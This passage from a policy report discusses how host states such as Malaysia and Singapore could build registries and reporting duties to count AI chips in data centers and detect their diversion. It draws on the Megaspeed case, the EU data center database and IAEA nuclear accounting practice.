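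The minister had a point if the facts were as he assumed, because Speedmatrix needed no permit to import its servers and the 2025 rule does not mention foreign customers who use chips that stay in Malaysia. But the government's position shifted the next day, when the ministry said it was working with customs to find out whether Speedmatrix's chips had left the country, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia probes possible chip re-exports by S'pore-based Megaspeed's subsidiary SpeedMatrix* (2026). On November 14 the home minister said that police had been investigating alleged chip diversion through Malaysia since April 2025, with MITI as the lead agency. He also named the central bank, the tax authority, the communications regulator, customs and the police, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia probing alleged Nvidia AI chip diversion since April 2025* (2026).

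By November 18 Malaysia was investigating Speedmatrix itself. Johari said he had received no evidence that data center tenants had re-exported chips, and that the government could proceed only once it had the shipping manifests. A state with a registry and a right of entry could have asked Speedmatrix to show inspectors the chips it had brought in, without waiting for the manifests.

Megaspeed denied the allegations and said it welcomed "appropriate government scrutiny". It also hired an American law firm to lead a "comprehensive census" of its chips, according to CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026). Cheong (2026) reported in *Megaspeed has hired a US law firm to review export control compliance* that the firm would also review the company's compliance with export controls. The census may turn out to be thorough, but Megaspeed chose who would do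 the counting, and Malaysian officials could not judge the result without recounting some of the racks themselves.

On the day he spoke about Speedmatrix, Johari also suggested a new law. Companies planning data centers would have to disclose who will operate them, where they are and how many graphics processors they are bringing in. Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia plans new law using data center power consumption* adds that operators would report their electricity use. The table applies the five questions to Malaysia as it stood, and then with such a law.

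| Question | Malaysia in November 2026 | With the floated law |
|---|---|---|
| Read the records | No general duty to submit chip records, so little to read | Officials would receive a chip number for each new site |
| Reproduce a total | Permits may show exits of US chips, and customs declarations some arrivals, but there is no opening count | Better data on arrivals at new sites, still no opening count |
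| Identify the hardware | Officials have visited sites, but it is unclear whether they checked serial numbers | No change announced |
| Enter without consent | Unclear for routine visits; a criminal investigation needs a suspected offense | No change announced |
| Impose a penalty | Yes for illegal exports and false customs declarations, but no evident offense of misstating the chips on site | Yes, if false disclosure becomes an offense |

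The visits in the table were by officials to data centers where Speedmatrix was a tenant. The ministry had to explain publicly that these visits were routine monitoring of the sector and did not clear the company. When a visit has no stated purpose or written result, the company can later cite it as a sign of approval.

The proposed law, as Johari described it, has gaps that careful drafting could still close. It would apply to applicants, but 55 of the 117 approved data center projects were already operating in November. It would require the name of each site's operator, but a developer might leave out a tenant like Speedmatrix, which brought its own servers. It would ask for the number of chips, with no mention of serial numbers. Tom's Hardware also criticized the plan for lacking physical audits, without which officials would be comparing one company declaration with another.

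A separate Digital Infrastructure (Data Center) Bill is due before the cabinet in 2027. Its stated aims are to address concerns about energy and water and to ensure that investment benefits the local digital economy, according to Xinhua's *Malaysia unveils circular economy framework, moves to regulate data centers* (2026). The announcement did not mention chips. But if the bill gives inspectors the right to enter data centers to check water and power use, adding a clause may be the easiest way to give them the right to count chips too.

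Malaysia already holds some records that would help a registry. Tan reported that MITI used the files of the Malaysian Investment Development Authority to state that one Megaspeed affiliate was neither an operator nor a tenant in the country, so those files apparently cover at least some tenants. The government also knows how much electricity supply it has approved for data centers, which was 12.3 gigawatts as of August, according to The Star's *12.3GW energy capacity approved for data centres as of August, Parliament told* (2026). At a rough rate of 1,000 H100s per megawatt, that would be enough for about 12 million chips. This is a ceiling on what companies might eventually install rather than an estimate of what is there now.

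Several bodies hold these records, and the totals have to be compared with care. The Star's *27 data centre projects worth RM225.97bil approved under task force* (2026) gives 27 projects approved since a Data Centre Task Force began work in February 2025, far fewer than 117. The two figures may well be consistent, since the larger one has no such start date, but somebody has to be responsible for reconciling them.

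The state would also have to choose which body does this work. The IAEA advises keeping nuclear accounting apart from anyone who promotes nuclear energy, and the same reasoning would count against choosing MITI or the investment authority. MITI describes itself as the "primary driver in positioning Malaysia as a preferred destination for quality investments", and the investment authority exists to attract the companies that a registry would oversee.

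### Singapore, where enforcement is ahead of counting

Singapore, by contrast, has clearly used powers that were in doubt across the border. The US Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026) stated that American agents and Singaporean law enforcement officials checked Megaspeed's site in June 2025 and interviewed its chief executive. Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes* reports that Singapore charged another executive in November 2026 over purchases of 917 servers that may have contained Nvidia chips.

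Singapore can impose penalties, and its officials can enter premises, at least as part of a criminal inquiry. This does not show that it could count the chips on its territory. The American investigation had begun in 2024, and its investigators had asked Nvidia for its sales records the month before the visit. A government can use a supplier's records to build a strong case against one company without knowing how many chips are in the country.

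Singapore's Digital Infrastructure Bill covers data centers and cloud providers. Tan Kiat How, a senior minister of state, argued for it in October 2026 by pointing to the damage that disruptions to these services could do to the economy and society, according to AsiaOne's *Digital Infrastructure Bill gives businesses certainty for long-term investments* (2026). Keeping services running is a sensible aim, but a regulator can pursue it without asking for serial numbers. On the public evidence, Singapore is well ahead of Malaysia on penalties, but whether it can read chip records or reproduce a total is unknown.

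### Nigeria's oil meters

Nigeria has had this kind of dependence for decades in its oil industry, which supplies much of the government's revenue. International oil companies ran the main export terminals and their meters. Government inspectors watched tankers load, but the state had little reliable measurement of its own between the well and the terminal. The Nigeria Extractive Industries Transparency Initiative (NEITI), a public body that audits the industry, raised the problem in its first audit, which covered 1999 to 2004, and kept calling for meters closer to the wells in later audits.

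The position of the meter matters because a terminal meter measures only the oil that reaches the terminal. If thieves tap a pipeline on the way, the stolen oil never enters the official export figure, and the state has to estimate the loss from what companies say they put into the pipe. Such estimates can differ widely. For a country that produces two million barrels a day, an estimated theft of 100,000 barrels a day is 5% of output, and an estimate of 400,000 is 20%. An audit that takes its data from the same companies cannot settle which estimate is right.

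Exports are also open to dispute. A government that suspects a company of declaring too little cannot prove it from the company's own meters. It needs outside evidence, such as records of what arrived in foreign ports.

A host state should find it easier to count chips than Nigeria has found it to measure oil. Crude mixes with water and gas, and meters can disagree even when nobody has tampered with them, whereas it is easy to check whether a server is in its rack. A state that misses a year of chip data can also go back and count again, which is impossible with oil that has been sold and burned. But the choice of measuring point matters for chips as it does for oil. If an operator reports chips only once it has installed them, the registry will miss those on the loading dock, on the spares shelf and in the repair shop, just as oil in an unmetered pipeline goes unrecorded.

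### What weak state systems cost nuclear inspectors

The IAEA has long experience of national authorities that cannot check their own operators. In 2019, the authorities in 20 states with at least one safeguarded facility had limited ability to validate operators' information before passing it on (IAEA, *The Safeguards Implementation Report for 2019*, 2020). Some authorities lacked legal powers, resources, technical skills or independence from the operators, and some states had no authority at all. In about a quarter of states, including ten with a safeguarded facility, nuclear law did not cover everything it needed to. The five questions are meant to identify much the same failures.

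Poor measurement by operators also created extra work. At 21 material balance areas, the agency found amounts of unaccounted-for material too large to be due to chance, and signs of bias or of poor measurement or accounting. It found no indication of diversion, but someone still had to spend time ruling it out.

In the nuclear system, much of that work falls on the agency's inspectors. They needed additional effort to get clarification or support from 21 states, and five states failed to provide timely access, equipment or services for planned work. The agency warned that such delays can keep it from meeting its technical objectives on time, but concluded that none of the problems raised a proliferation concern. Weak state systems made the inspections slower and more expensive but did not stop the agency from reaching conclusions. Without such an agency behind a chip registry, errors caused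 by the same weaknesses would remain in the registry's figures.

State systems also improve slowly. The 2019 report describes only modest progress over the preceding years. Since 2004 the IAEA has offered a peer review in which its staff and outside experts examine a state's laws, accounting, trade controls, information systems, inspections and staffing, usually over three to seven working days. A similar visit would be a good way to put the five questions to a data center regulator, because the regulator's own officials have an incentive to rate themselves generously. But the review is voluntary, so some of the states that most need one may never ask for it. In about 17 years, the IAEA had carried out only 24 missions in 23 countries (IAEA 2021).

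### Who should do what

A state can safely leave a task to the operator if someone else could later repeat the work and catch mistakes. Many tasks meet this standard.

| Task | Who may do it | Why the state can let go of it |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the asset inventory, telemetry and access logs | Operator | It needs them to run the site, and inspectors can compare them with the hardware |
| Supply the data in the state's format | Operator | Only its staff know its systems, and officials can reject a bad file |
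| Move, open or switch off servers during an inspection | Operator | It answers to customers for any damage, and an official can watch |
| Explain discrepancies | Operator | It knows what happened, and the state decides whether to accept the explanation |
| Build and maintain the registry's software | Contractor | Another firm can take over, provided that the state owns the code and the data |
| Recalculate totals and match serial numbers | Contractor | Anyone with the same data can repeat the calculation |
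| Identify chips in racks that officials have chosen | Contractor | The skill is scarce, and a second expert can check a few racks again |

The state should hire and pay the contractor, which rules out a census like Megaspeed's as a substitute. The contractor should also do no business with the operator, which may be hard to arrange in a small country where the same few technology firms serve everyone.

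That leaves four tasks the state has to keep, however few people it has.

A registry needs rules for what it counts, including when a chip counts as "removed". At the example campus, the total was either 20,000 or 20,160 depending on that definition, and both figures were honest. An operator will naturally choose the definition that suits its own systems. A contractor can explain the options, but a body that answers to the public should make the choice, because it affects who has to report and who has broken the law.

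**Choosing what to inspect.** If the operator picks the racks to be inspected, or learns of the choice a week ahead, it needs to have only those racks in order. Nobody can detect the harm afterwards, because there is no evidence of what was in the uninspected racks. A contractor could list suspicious sites, but an official should make the final selection and reveal it as late as possible.

The state needs to hold its own copy of the operator's data. Suppose the operator's file for March lists 2,500 servers, and in June an inspector finds 2,497, with no removals reported in between. A state with a dated copy of the March file can demand an explanation for the three missing servers. If it has only a login to the operator's website, someone at the company could change the March entry to 2,497 and the discrepancy would disappear. The copy also protects the state if the operator deletes old records,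 stops cooperating or leaves the country. It should not be stored in a cloud account run by the company it describes, and this needs attention because many governments already keep their files with the hyperscalers they would be regulating.

**Imposing penalties.** A fine needs a legal basis, a hearing and a right of appeal, and a private firm can provide none of these. Deciding not to fine an operator matters just as much, and a contractor that hopes to work for the industry later would have a reason to be lenient.

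None of these tasks requires a large engineering staff. In a country with a few dozen big sites, a small office with a lawyer, a data analyst and a few inspectors could probably manage all four, although no host state seems to have tried. It could start writing definitions right away, and start collecting dated copies as well if operators agree to supply them. It would need a law before it could carry out unannounced inspections or impose fines.

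## Writing the reporting duty

The law that lets officials enter data centers and impose fines should also require companies to hand over their records. Otherwise the state gets only what each operator chooses to send. The duty has to specify who reports, above what size, what they send, how often, in what format, to which office and under what confidentiality rules. No well-tested duty of this kind exists for AI chips, and the closest precedent is a European Union database on the energy and water that data centers use.

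### The EU database and the sites that never reported

In 2023 the EU revised its Energy Efficiency Directive to require data center operators to report their energy and water use, and a regulation of March 2024 set out the details. It applies to sites whose computing equipment has an installed power demand of at least 500 kilowatts, according to Landmark Chambers' *The EU Data Centre Regulation*, a post on a London barristers' blog. Operators report energy demand and consumption, water input and the reuse of waste heat. The regulation also uses four sustainability indicators, including power usage effectiveness, which is the whole site's energy use divided by that of its computing equipment.

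These figures would not reveal how many AI chips a site has, but the response to the duty shows how incomplete and unreliable such reporting can be. Only 36% of eligible data centers, about 770, had reported by April 2026, according to *How Big Tech wrote secrecy into EU law* (Schmidt and Joyner, 2026). That implies about 2,140 eligible sites, of which nearly 1,370 had sent nothing. The European Commission, the EU's executive, considered only 80% of the reported data accurate and reliable. If the bad data were spread evenly, the EU would have good figures for about 29% of eligible sites.

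The duty was still fairly new, and the response may improve. But EU governments have far more staff and legal power than the typical host state, so a host state shouldn't expect a law alone to fill its registry. The Commission could at least calculate a response rate, because it had an estimate of how many sites ought to report. A chip registry needs a similar list of expected reporters, compiled from sources other than the reports, and a fine for those that don't report.

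### Who has to report

Several companies may qualify as the one that has to report. At the data center in Johor, YTL owned the site, Speedmatrix reportedly ran the chips, and Alibaba reportedly used them.

The legal owner of the chips can say who holds title and whether a sale is planned, but it may be a foreign leasing company that has never seen the hardware and has no staff in the host state to answer questions or pay a fine. The operator has the inventory, the repair tickets and physical access to the hall, and the EU puts its reporting duty on operators. However, "data center operator" could mean the landlord, who may not know what its tenants have installed. Putting the duty on tenants works only if the state knows who they are.

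The law should probably require whoever runs the chips to report them, even if that company only rents the space, and require landlords to name their tenants. In Johor, Speedmatrix would have had to report its chips, and YTL, its landlord, would have had to name it as a tenant. If Speedmatrix had not reported, officials would have seen a tenant with no matching report. The duty should also cover sites that are already running, which Malaysia's proposed law might not.

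A state could instead put the duty on whoever imports or sells the chips. This would work well for new imports, since the importer has the invoice and the shipping list. It would miss chips already in the country and most of what happens to a chip after delivery.

### How large a site has to be

The EU sets its threshold in kilowatts, which suits a law about energy. An electricity supplier can confirm the figure, and a company can't easily dispute it. But kilowatts are an imprecise measure for a chip registry, because a bank's ordinary servers can draw 500 kilowatts without a single AI chip. As chips get more efficient, a site can also fit more computing power under the same limit.

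American export rules use total processing performance, or TPP. A chip's TPP is the number of trillions of operations it can perform per second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works with. If a chip supports several lengths, the highest result counts. Nvidia's H100 can perform about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8 = 15,832.

An American rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 uses this measure for remote access, in which a customer abroad rents chips over the internet. Suppliers need a license if they know that chips will go to a data center that provides more than 12,000,000 TPP to companies headquartered in Macau or in a country under an American arms embargo, such as China, or to companies with a parent there. For the H100 the conversion is:

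12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 = 757.96

So 758 H100s exceed the threshold. The figures for an older and a newer Nvidia chip are quite different:

| Chip | 8-bit operations per second, in trillions | TPP per chip | Chips needed to exceed 12,000,000 | Servers of eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 624 | 4,992 | 2,404 | 301 |
| H100 | 1,979 | 15,832 | 758 | 95 |
| B200 | 4,500 | 36,000 | 334 | 42 |

If the example campus held H100s, a customer renting just under 4% of them would exceed the threshold. An official could not work this out from a chip count alone, which is a good reason to record chip models too. Suppliers should have the figures ready, because applicants for American licenses must already state the total TPP of each item, according to the copy of the regulations on CustomsMobile.

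Any threshold gives companies a reason to split their hardware into smaller lots. The American rule addresses this by adding up computing power across "linked data centers", which Morrison Foerster describes as facilities networked to share resources and balance workloads as a unified whole. Two linked sites that each rent 400 H100s to the same Chinese company would together exceed the limit. A registry can more simply add up everything a company runs in the country, linked or not, so that officials don't have to understand the company's network.

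An earlier American proposal set its threshold far higher. In September 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, proposed that American companies report quarterly on large AI training runs and computing clusters. A cluster would have counted if it could perform more than 10^20 operations per second and had fast enough internal connections. The proposal rested on an executive order by President Biden, which President Trump revoked in January 2025 before the Bureau issued a final rule.

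The 2024 design would also have been a poor fit for a weak regulator. Companies would have sent a short notice, and the Bureau would have replied with questions to answer within 30 days. That process works only if the regulator knows what to ask.

Converted roughly into H100s, the thresholds range very widely:

| Threshold | Source | Number of H100s |
|---|---|---|
| 16 H100s or their equivalent | Draft treaty by Scher and colleagues | 16 |
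| 1,000,000 TPP | Model clause at the end of this section | 64 |
| 500 kilowatts | EU database | About 500 |
| 12,000,000 TPP | American remote access rule | 758 |
| 1 megawatt | *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* | About 1,000 |
| 10^20 operations per second | American proposal of 2024 | About 101,000 at 16-bit speed, half that at 8-bit |

The 2024 proposal would not have covered the example campus, which has 20,000 chips. A registry meant to detect diversion needs a much lower threshold, since a few dozen servers are worth smuggling. But if every laboratory with two servers has to report, a small office will spend its time on reports from universities. A threshold of 1,000,000 TPP, or eight H100 servers across all of a company's sites, seems a reasonable compromise, though there is nothing special about the number. At that level, a company would need a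 dozen unregistered affiliates, each just under the limit, to assemble the computing power at which the American rule applies.

### What to report

The duty should cover every field in the registry, including serial numbers, which companies may object to supplying. American exporters of high-performance computers to certain countries have had to report serial numbers for years under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 743*, which collects the special reporting rules in American export law. Their reports also include the end user's name and address, the carrier, the air waybill or bill of lading number, the model numbers and the computers' performance level. Exporters must sign a statement that the information is accurate to the best of their knowledge. Exporters of thermal imaging cameras must also report model and serial numbers if they send more than 100 cameras to one of a limited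 group of countries without an individual license.

Chip factories have a lighter duty under the same rules. Each quarter, they report the chip designer, product and quantity for the customers covered, along with a form for vetting the end user. These reports may be enough to follow a factory's sales, but they don't list serial numbers, so they would not help an inspector find out whether a particular chip is still in its rack.

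Operators will resist reporting the main user more than any other field, since customer lists are commercially valuable, but this field has become much harder to leave out. Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) reports that the Bureau said in 2009, and again in 2014, that renting out computing power over the internet was not an export. Under the new rule, where the customer is headquartered can determine whether a chip needs a license. Data centers that already rent out more than 12,000,000 TPP to the companies concerned have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license or "face future export restrictions". Operators therefore have to find out who their large customers are anyway. A Federal Register notice on chip exports to China likewise requires, as a license condition, that the recipient vet its customers to keep unauthorized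 parties from using the chips remotely.

An operator should report the account holder and, if the account holder resells the computing time, any large customers of the reseller that the operator knows of. "Not known" should be an acceptable answer, because forbidding blanks encourages operators to guess. The state can then ask the reseller. A declared purpose for each chip is probably not worth collecting at first, since neither the operator nor the state could check it.

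The state could accept all of these fields as a summary, or it could also ask for the raw records from which the operator compiled its report: inventory entries, delivery tickets, shipping logs, repair tickets and disposal records. If the operator of the example campus reports that 150 servers arrived, an official with only that figure can enter it or reject it. An official who also has the delivery tickets and counts 153 of them can ask about the other three servers, or 24 chips. Raw records are also dated, so an entry made in March and changed in September may show both dates.

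Raw records are bulky, and badge logs and repair tickets contain the names of employees who have done nothing wrong. The operator can therefore keep building access logs and detailed telemetry itself, provided the duty requires it to retain them for long enough and produce them on request. The duty should not cover customers' data at all.

### How often, and in what format

An annual report takes little work, but if someone removed servers in January, the state would not learn of it for a year or more. Chip factories report to the Bureau quarterly, with 30 days to file. On that schedule, a server that left the example campus on January 1 could go unreported until April 30, which is 119 days. Exporters of high-performance computers have until the end of the month after shipment to report. A continuous feed would be faster, but a small office would have nobody to watch it and would need a way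 to tell a fault in the feed from a missing server.

A better duty would combine a full list every quarter with short notices whenever chips move. Each new list should match the book inventory that officials work out from the notices. Software can check this by serial number, so a person needs to review only the exceptions. The burden on the operator would be modest. With 400 chip replacements a year, the example campus would report about 33 in a typical month, plus deliveries and removals. The operator should give notice before any chip leaves the country, because officials can do little about a server that is already abroad.

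The state can design its own form or accept whatever each operator's database produces. A common form lets a small office compare companies and process all their reports with the same software. The EU database has a common user interface and connection for automatic transfers, so that all sites report in the same way. But the operator's staff have to translate its records into the form, and they can make mistakes or leave things out. A careful state would ask for a standard table with one row per chip, along with the unedited records behind it, and require the same identifiers in both. Officials could then work mainly from the table and trace a few rows back to the original records.

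The files have to be machine-readable. American exporters of high-performance computers must deliver their reports to the Bureau by courier, which would work poorly for 20,000 serial numbers.

### Who receives the reports

Within the host state, the reports should go to the office that runs the registry, and preferably not to the agency that attracts data center investment. But a foreign government may receive better information about the same chips. This could now happen in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, the five countries covered by the American rule of November 2026. The rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), requires suppliers to have a license to send advanced chips to any of these countries or to transfer such chips within them.

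The license requirement does not apply to chips for companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in the United States, "provided certain reporting requirements are met". Microsoft, Amazon, Oracle and Google all have their headquarters there, so in the five countries the largest cloud companies can bring in chips without individual licenses if the reports are filed, while a local company has to apply.

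Morrison Foerster notes that the exporter, reexporter or transferor has to make the report. This may be the chip company, a server manufacturer or a distributor, and need not be the company that runs the data center. The rule's summary does not list the contents of the report, name its recipient or mention a copy for the host state. The Bureau's older special reports, which are a fair guide to its practice, go to the Bureau, and the rules for them do not provide for copies to the destination country. A host state should assume that it will not receive a copy unless it arranges for one.

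Officials in Washington might then have a list of the American companies' chip deliveries to Johor that officials in Kuala Lumpur lack. The Bureau also plans to monitor for countries that tolerate evasion of the rule and may respond with import restrictions or further license requirements, so Malaysia could face penalties based on data it has never seen.

The five governments can ask the Bureau for copies, and until January 19, 2027, they can do so formally in comments on the rule. A surer remedy is a domestic law requiring any company that reports chips in the country to a foreign government to give the registry the same report on the same day. Some foreign laws might forbid this, but the state could still require the company to disclose that a report exists. Even with copies, the state would know mainly about deliveries, so it would still need its own reports on chips that move, fail or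 change hands.

American reporting conditions can also change quickly. The United States made licenses subject to "rigorous security and reporting requirements" when it announced an authorization for certain Middle Eastern countries, according to Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026). But the United Arab Emirates has had license-free access to advanced chips since July 2026, so a registry there that depended on license paperwork could lose its source of data.

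### Secrecy toward the public and toward the regulator

Operators will ask for confidentiality, and some of their requests will be reasonable. The EU's experience shows that a single paragraph on confidentiality can make a large difference.

The Commission's first draft, in December 2023, provided for publishing the data "in aggregated form". Microsoft and DigitalEurope, a lobby group whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta, both proposed an identical new article that classified all information on individual data centers as confidential. Schmidt and Joyner revealed that the final regulation of March 2024 contained this article almost word for word. The article requires the Commission and member states to keep each site's data confidential and to treat it as commercially sensitive when someone files a freedom of information request. Landmark Chambers points out that the consultation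 was much broader than these two submissions, and that both contained other suggestions that the Commission did not adopt.

Microsoft gave commercial and security reasons. It argued that figures on electricity and data traffic would show competitors which markets were growing and where to invest. It also warned that attackers could use a site's total bandwidth to work out how much traffic would overwhelm it, and that data broken down more finely than by month would help them tell whether an attack was working. Some sites that hold government data are in secret locations, and Microsoft thought it unclear who would decide whether a site qualified for the directive's defense exemption.

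The Commission told the journalists that confidentiality had always been part of its proposal. An official added that it had received many comments on the topic and had adopted a text reflecting them. According to people close to the matter, the Commission privately feared that operators would stop reporting if it published each site's data. That fear may be justified, but secrecy was evidently not enough to make operators report, since 64% of eligible sites failed to do so even with the secrecy clause in place. A regulator that can penalize operators for not reporting has less need to offer them secrecy.

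Ten legal scholars told Schmidt and Joyner that the clause could violate EU transparency rules. Their main concern was the Aarhus Convention, a treaty that gives the public access to environmental information. It allows governments to protect commercial secrets, but they must interpret this exception narrowly and consider the public interest. In 2010 the EU's Court of Justice held that authorities must weigh these interests in each individual case. Legislators may set criteria for the decision but may not replace it with a general rule. The convention's compliance committee reached a similar conclusion about Slovakia, whose nuclear authority had declared whole categories of information secret and left officials no discretion to release them. The EU clause looks vulnerable on these precedents, and Landmark Chambers expects it to fare badly if someone complains to the committee.

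In May 2026, 35 members of the European Parliament asked the Commission to delete the clause. The Commission was already revising the regulation and signaled that it intended to keep the clause largely intact (Joyner and Schmidt, 2026, *MEPs demand Commission scrap 'unlawful' secrecy on data centre environmental footprint*). The Commission does plan to publish sustainability scores for individual data centers, based on a few indicators.

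The most useful part of the EU regulation for a chip registry is its rule on government access, which attracted little controversy. Each member state has access to all the data from sites on its own territory, and the Commission has access to everything. The secrecy applies to the public, not to the regulator. An operator negotiating with a weaker government may blur this distinction by presenting an inspector's request for data as the same threat as a competitor's. None of Microsoft's reasons would justify withholding records from the regulator. A chip registry does not compete with the operator, and it can't work without data on where the chips are.

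The security argument has some force when the regulator's own security is poor. A file that gives the exact location of 20,000 expensive chips would interest thieves as well as spies. The state can reduce the risk by storing customers' names separately from chip locations and limiting who can open either file, but it should not accept a summary in place of the records.

Some secrecy toward the public is sensible too. Publishing serial numbers or rack positions would help thieves and bring the public little benefit. Publishing regional totals is more useful, because journalists, researchers and local residents can sometimes spot errors that officials have missed, such as a large data center in a district where the registry shows no chips. Electricity and water figures may also count as environmental information, which countries that have joined the Aarhus Convention cannot simply declare secret.

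A confidentiality clause that allows only the registry to see the data may also prevent it from telling customs about a missing server. Similarly, an EU member state sees only the data for its own sites, so it could not match a server's departure with its arrival across the border. A host state should therefore allow its registry to share records with other agencies, and with foreign governments where an agreement provides for it.

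### A model reporting clause

The text below combines these choices. A government would need to adapt it to its own law, especially the penalties. The deadlines are suggestions.

1. **Operators.** A company that runs AI chips in this country must report them to the Registry if all the chips it runs here have a combined total processing performance of 1,000,000 or more. This applies whether or not the company owns the chips or the building.

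2. **Landlords.** A company that provides data center space to others must give the Registry each tenant's name, location in the building and monthly electricity use.

3. **Full list.** Within 60 days of this law taking effect, and within 15 days of the end of each quarter, the operator must list every AI chip it holds, including chips in storage, switched off or away for repair. For each chip, the list must give the manufacturer, model, serial number, server, site and hall, legal owner, operator, main user and date of arrival. The operator must mark any fact it does not know as "not known".

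4. **Movements.** The operator must report each arrival, removal and replacement within three working days, and must notify the Registry before a chip leaves the country. A chip is "removed" when it leaves the site, whatever its status in the operator's accounts.

5. **Raw records.** With each report, the operator must supply complete, unedited copies of the inventory entries, delivery tickets, shipping logs, repair tickets and disposal records that support it, with their original identifiers and times and an explanation of any codes. Totals and summaries do not satisfy this duty. The Registry may keep these copies.

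6. **Records on request.** The operator must keep the records in paragraph 5, its access logs and its hourly power data for five years, and must produce them within five working days of a request. Nothing in this law requires it to disclose the content of customers' data.

7. **Foreign reports.** A company that reports chips in this country to a foreign government must give the Registry a copy on the same day. If foreign law forbids this, the company must inform the Registry that the report exists.

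8. **Responsibility.** A named director must sign each report. A company that reports late, leaves out chips or knowingly gives false information commits an offense, even if no chip has left the country.

9. **Confidentiality.** The Registry must not publish serial numbers, positions within a building or customers' names. It must publish regional totals every year and decide other public requests case by case. It may share any record with customs, the tax authority, the police and the courts, and with foreign or international authorities under an agreement. No contract or claim of commercial secrecy allows a company to withhold a record from the Registry.

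## Checking operators' records against outside records

An operator can meet every reporting deadline and still send the state a false list. To detect this, officials have to compare the list with records that others made for their own purposes, a process accountants call reconciliation. For example, an electricity company measures a data center's consumption to bill for it, regardless of how many chips the operator has declared.

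Officials should compare the records in both directions. The IAEA's accounting handbook advises inspectors to follow entries "to their source and from the source to the record". Officials who check each line of the operator's list against an invoice will find wrong entries, but to find servers the operator left out, they need to start from the suppliers' invoices and look for each server in the list. A small agency should probably spend more of its time on the second check, since omissions are the bigger danger.

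### A chip balance

Suppose officials draw up accounts for the example campus starting from an earlier count of 17,500 chips, then supervise a new count that finds 19,940.

| Line | Chips | Operator's record | Outside record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier physical inventory | 17,500 | Count sheets | The state's own copy of the count |
| Received | + 4,000 | Delivery tickets | Manufacturer's shipment list, customs entries |
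| Shipped out | − 1,200 | Shipping log | Export declarations, the receiving site's list |
| Destroyed | − 300 | Disposal record | Recycler's certificate |
| Book inventory | 20,000 | | |
| New physical inventory | 19,940 | | |
| Unaccounted-for chips | 60 | | |

The record of 300 destroyed chips deserves the most suspicion because no chips are left to count. A recycler's certificate is better evidence than the operator's note, but the operator pays the recycler. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments could buy broken chips at a reduced price to certify their destruction and make sure nobody repairs them. Sending an official to watch the shredding would be cheaper.

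To trace the 60 unaccounted-for chips, officials compare serial numbers and ask the operator about each chip that is in the books but not in the count. The operator replies that 45 of them are away for repair, and its repair tickets support this. Because the tickets are the operator's own records, officials also ask the repair shop which chips it is holding, and all 45 are on its list. The operator had failed to report their removal, so officials record it, which lowers the book inventory by 45 to 19,955.

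Another ten chips were in their racks, but the counting team had missed their labels and scanned the ones next to them twice. The software discarded the duplicates. A recount of those racks raises the physical inventory to 19,950.

19,955 − 19,950 = 5 chips unresolved

The error in the books came from the repairs, and the error in the count came from the scans. An official who subtracted 55 from 60 without correcting either error would get the right difference but leave both totals in the registry wrong.

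Five chips are only 0.025% of the campus's stock, but losing five every quarter would add up to 20 in a year. The IAEA handbook therefore tells authorities to watch the cumulative figure as well as the figure for each period.

### Shipment lists, export reports and customs entries

The manufacturer's shipment list is the best outside record of what arrived. It should give the models and quantities shipped, usually with serial numbers, and the manufacturer has good reason to keep it accurate because it bills customers on the same basis. Scher and colleagues propose collecting several years of sales records from chip makers and from server companies such as Dell and Supermicro. A registry may need both, because Nvidia's records may end with the sale of a chip to a server company. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) also envisages a census of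 existing chips based on chip makers' records. A host state could use such a census as its opening inventory.

Recent papers on verification generally favor tracking chips over searching for buildings. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* says chip tracking is likely to be more reliable, partly because the supply chain is narrow and covert data centers may be hard to detect. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, report that researchers have traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, though not necessarily to a building. Of the rest, 1.12 million are attributed to China and 3.36 million to a mix of smaller known companies and unknown owners. That last group probably includes many of the local firms a host state knows least about.

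A shipment list covers chips only up to the first delivery, so it does not show resales, and the buyer's name may be false. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have taken between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China, and many of those chips presumably appear in sales records under a lawful buyer's name.

A small state can't order Nvidia to hand over its sales records, but it can require operators to authorize their suppliers to send shipment lists directly to the registry, so that operators can't remove entries. It can also demand records from distributors on its own territory. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* proposes that regional coalitions in Southeast Asia and elsewhere coordinate inspections and verify local reporting. Neighboring states could also request shipment lists together, which a supplier would find harder to ignore than a request from one customer's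 government.

Under nuclear accounting rules, a receiver whose count differs from the supplier's first enters the supplier's figure, then reports the difference as a separate entry. Suppose a server company's list for the 4,000 new chips shows 500 servers, but staff at the example campus scan only 499. If the operator enters only 499, nobody will see that a server went missing on the way, whereas entering 500 and then a difference of one means somebody has to explain it.

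Exporters' reports to their own government often come from the same sales ledger as the shipment list, so they add little evidence about quantity. But officials can still compare any end user the exporter named with the main user in the operator's report. The registry can get copies under the model clause, unless foreign law forbids it.

Customs entries are much easier to obtain, because the host state already has them. A registry needs only an agreement with the customs service and, in some countries, an exception to its secrecy rules. For a small agency, customs entries may be the best place to start, though Scher and colleagues do not include them in their list of ways to find chips. Customs entries can reveal an importer unknown to the registry, which an operator's inventory cannot.

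A customs entry typically gives the importer, value, weight and tariff code, but no serial numbers. The codes group AI servers with ordinary computers, so officials have to look for unusual values. Scher and colleagues put the price of 16 H100s at about $500,000 in 2025, or $250,000 for an eight-chip server. A shipment of 50 "computers" worth $12.5 million is therefore unlikely to contain ordinary ones. Goods in free zones or in transit may have no full import entry at all. A state can partly address these problems by requiring serial numbers with every declaration of AI servers, including those bound for free zones.

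Officials can also compare their country's import totals with the export totals its trading partners publish. A large, persistent gap would be worth investigating, but the totals rarely match exactly, because goods often travel through a third country and the two customs services may record different origins or destinations.

### Electricity meters and the power check

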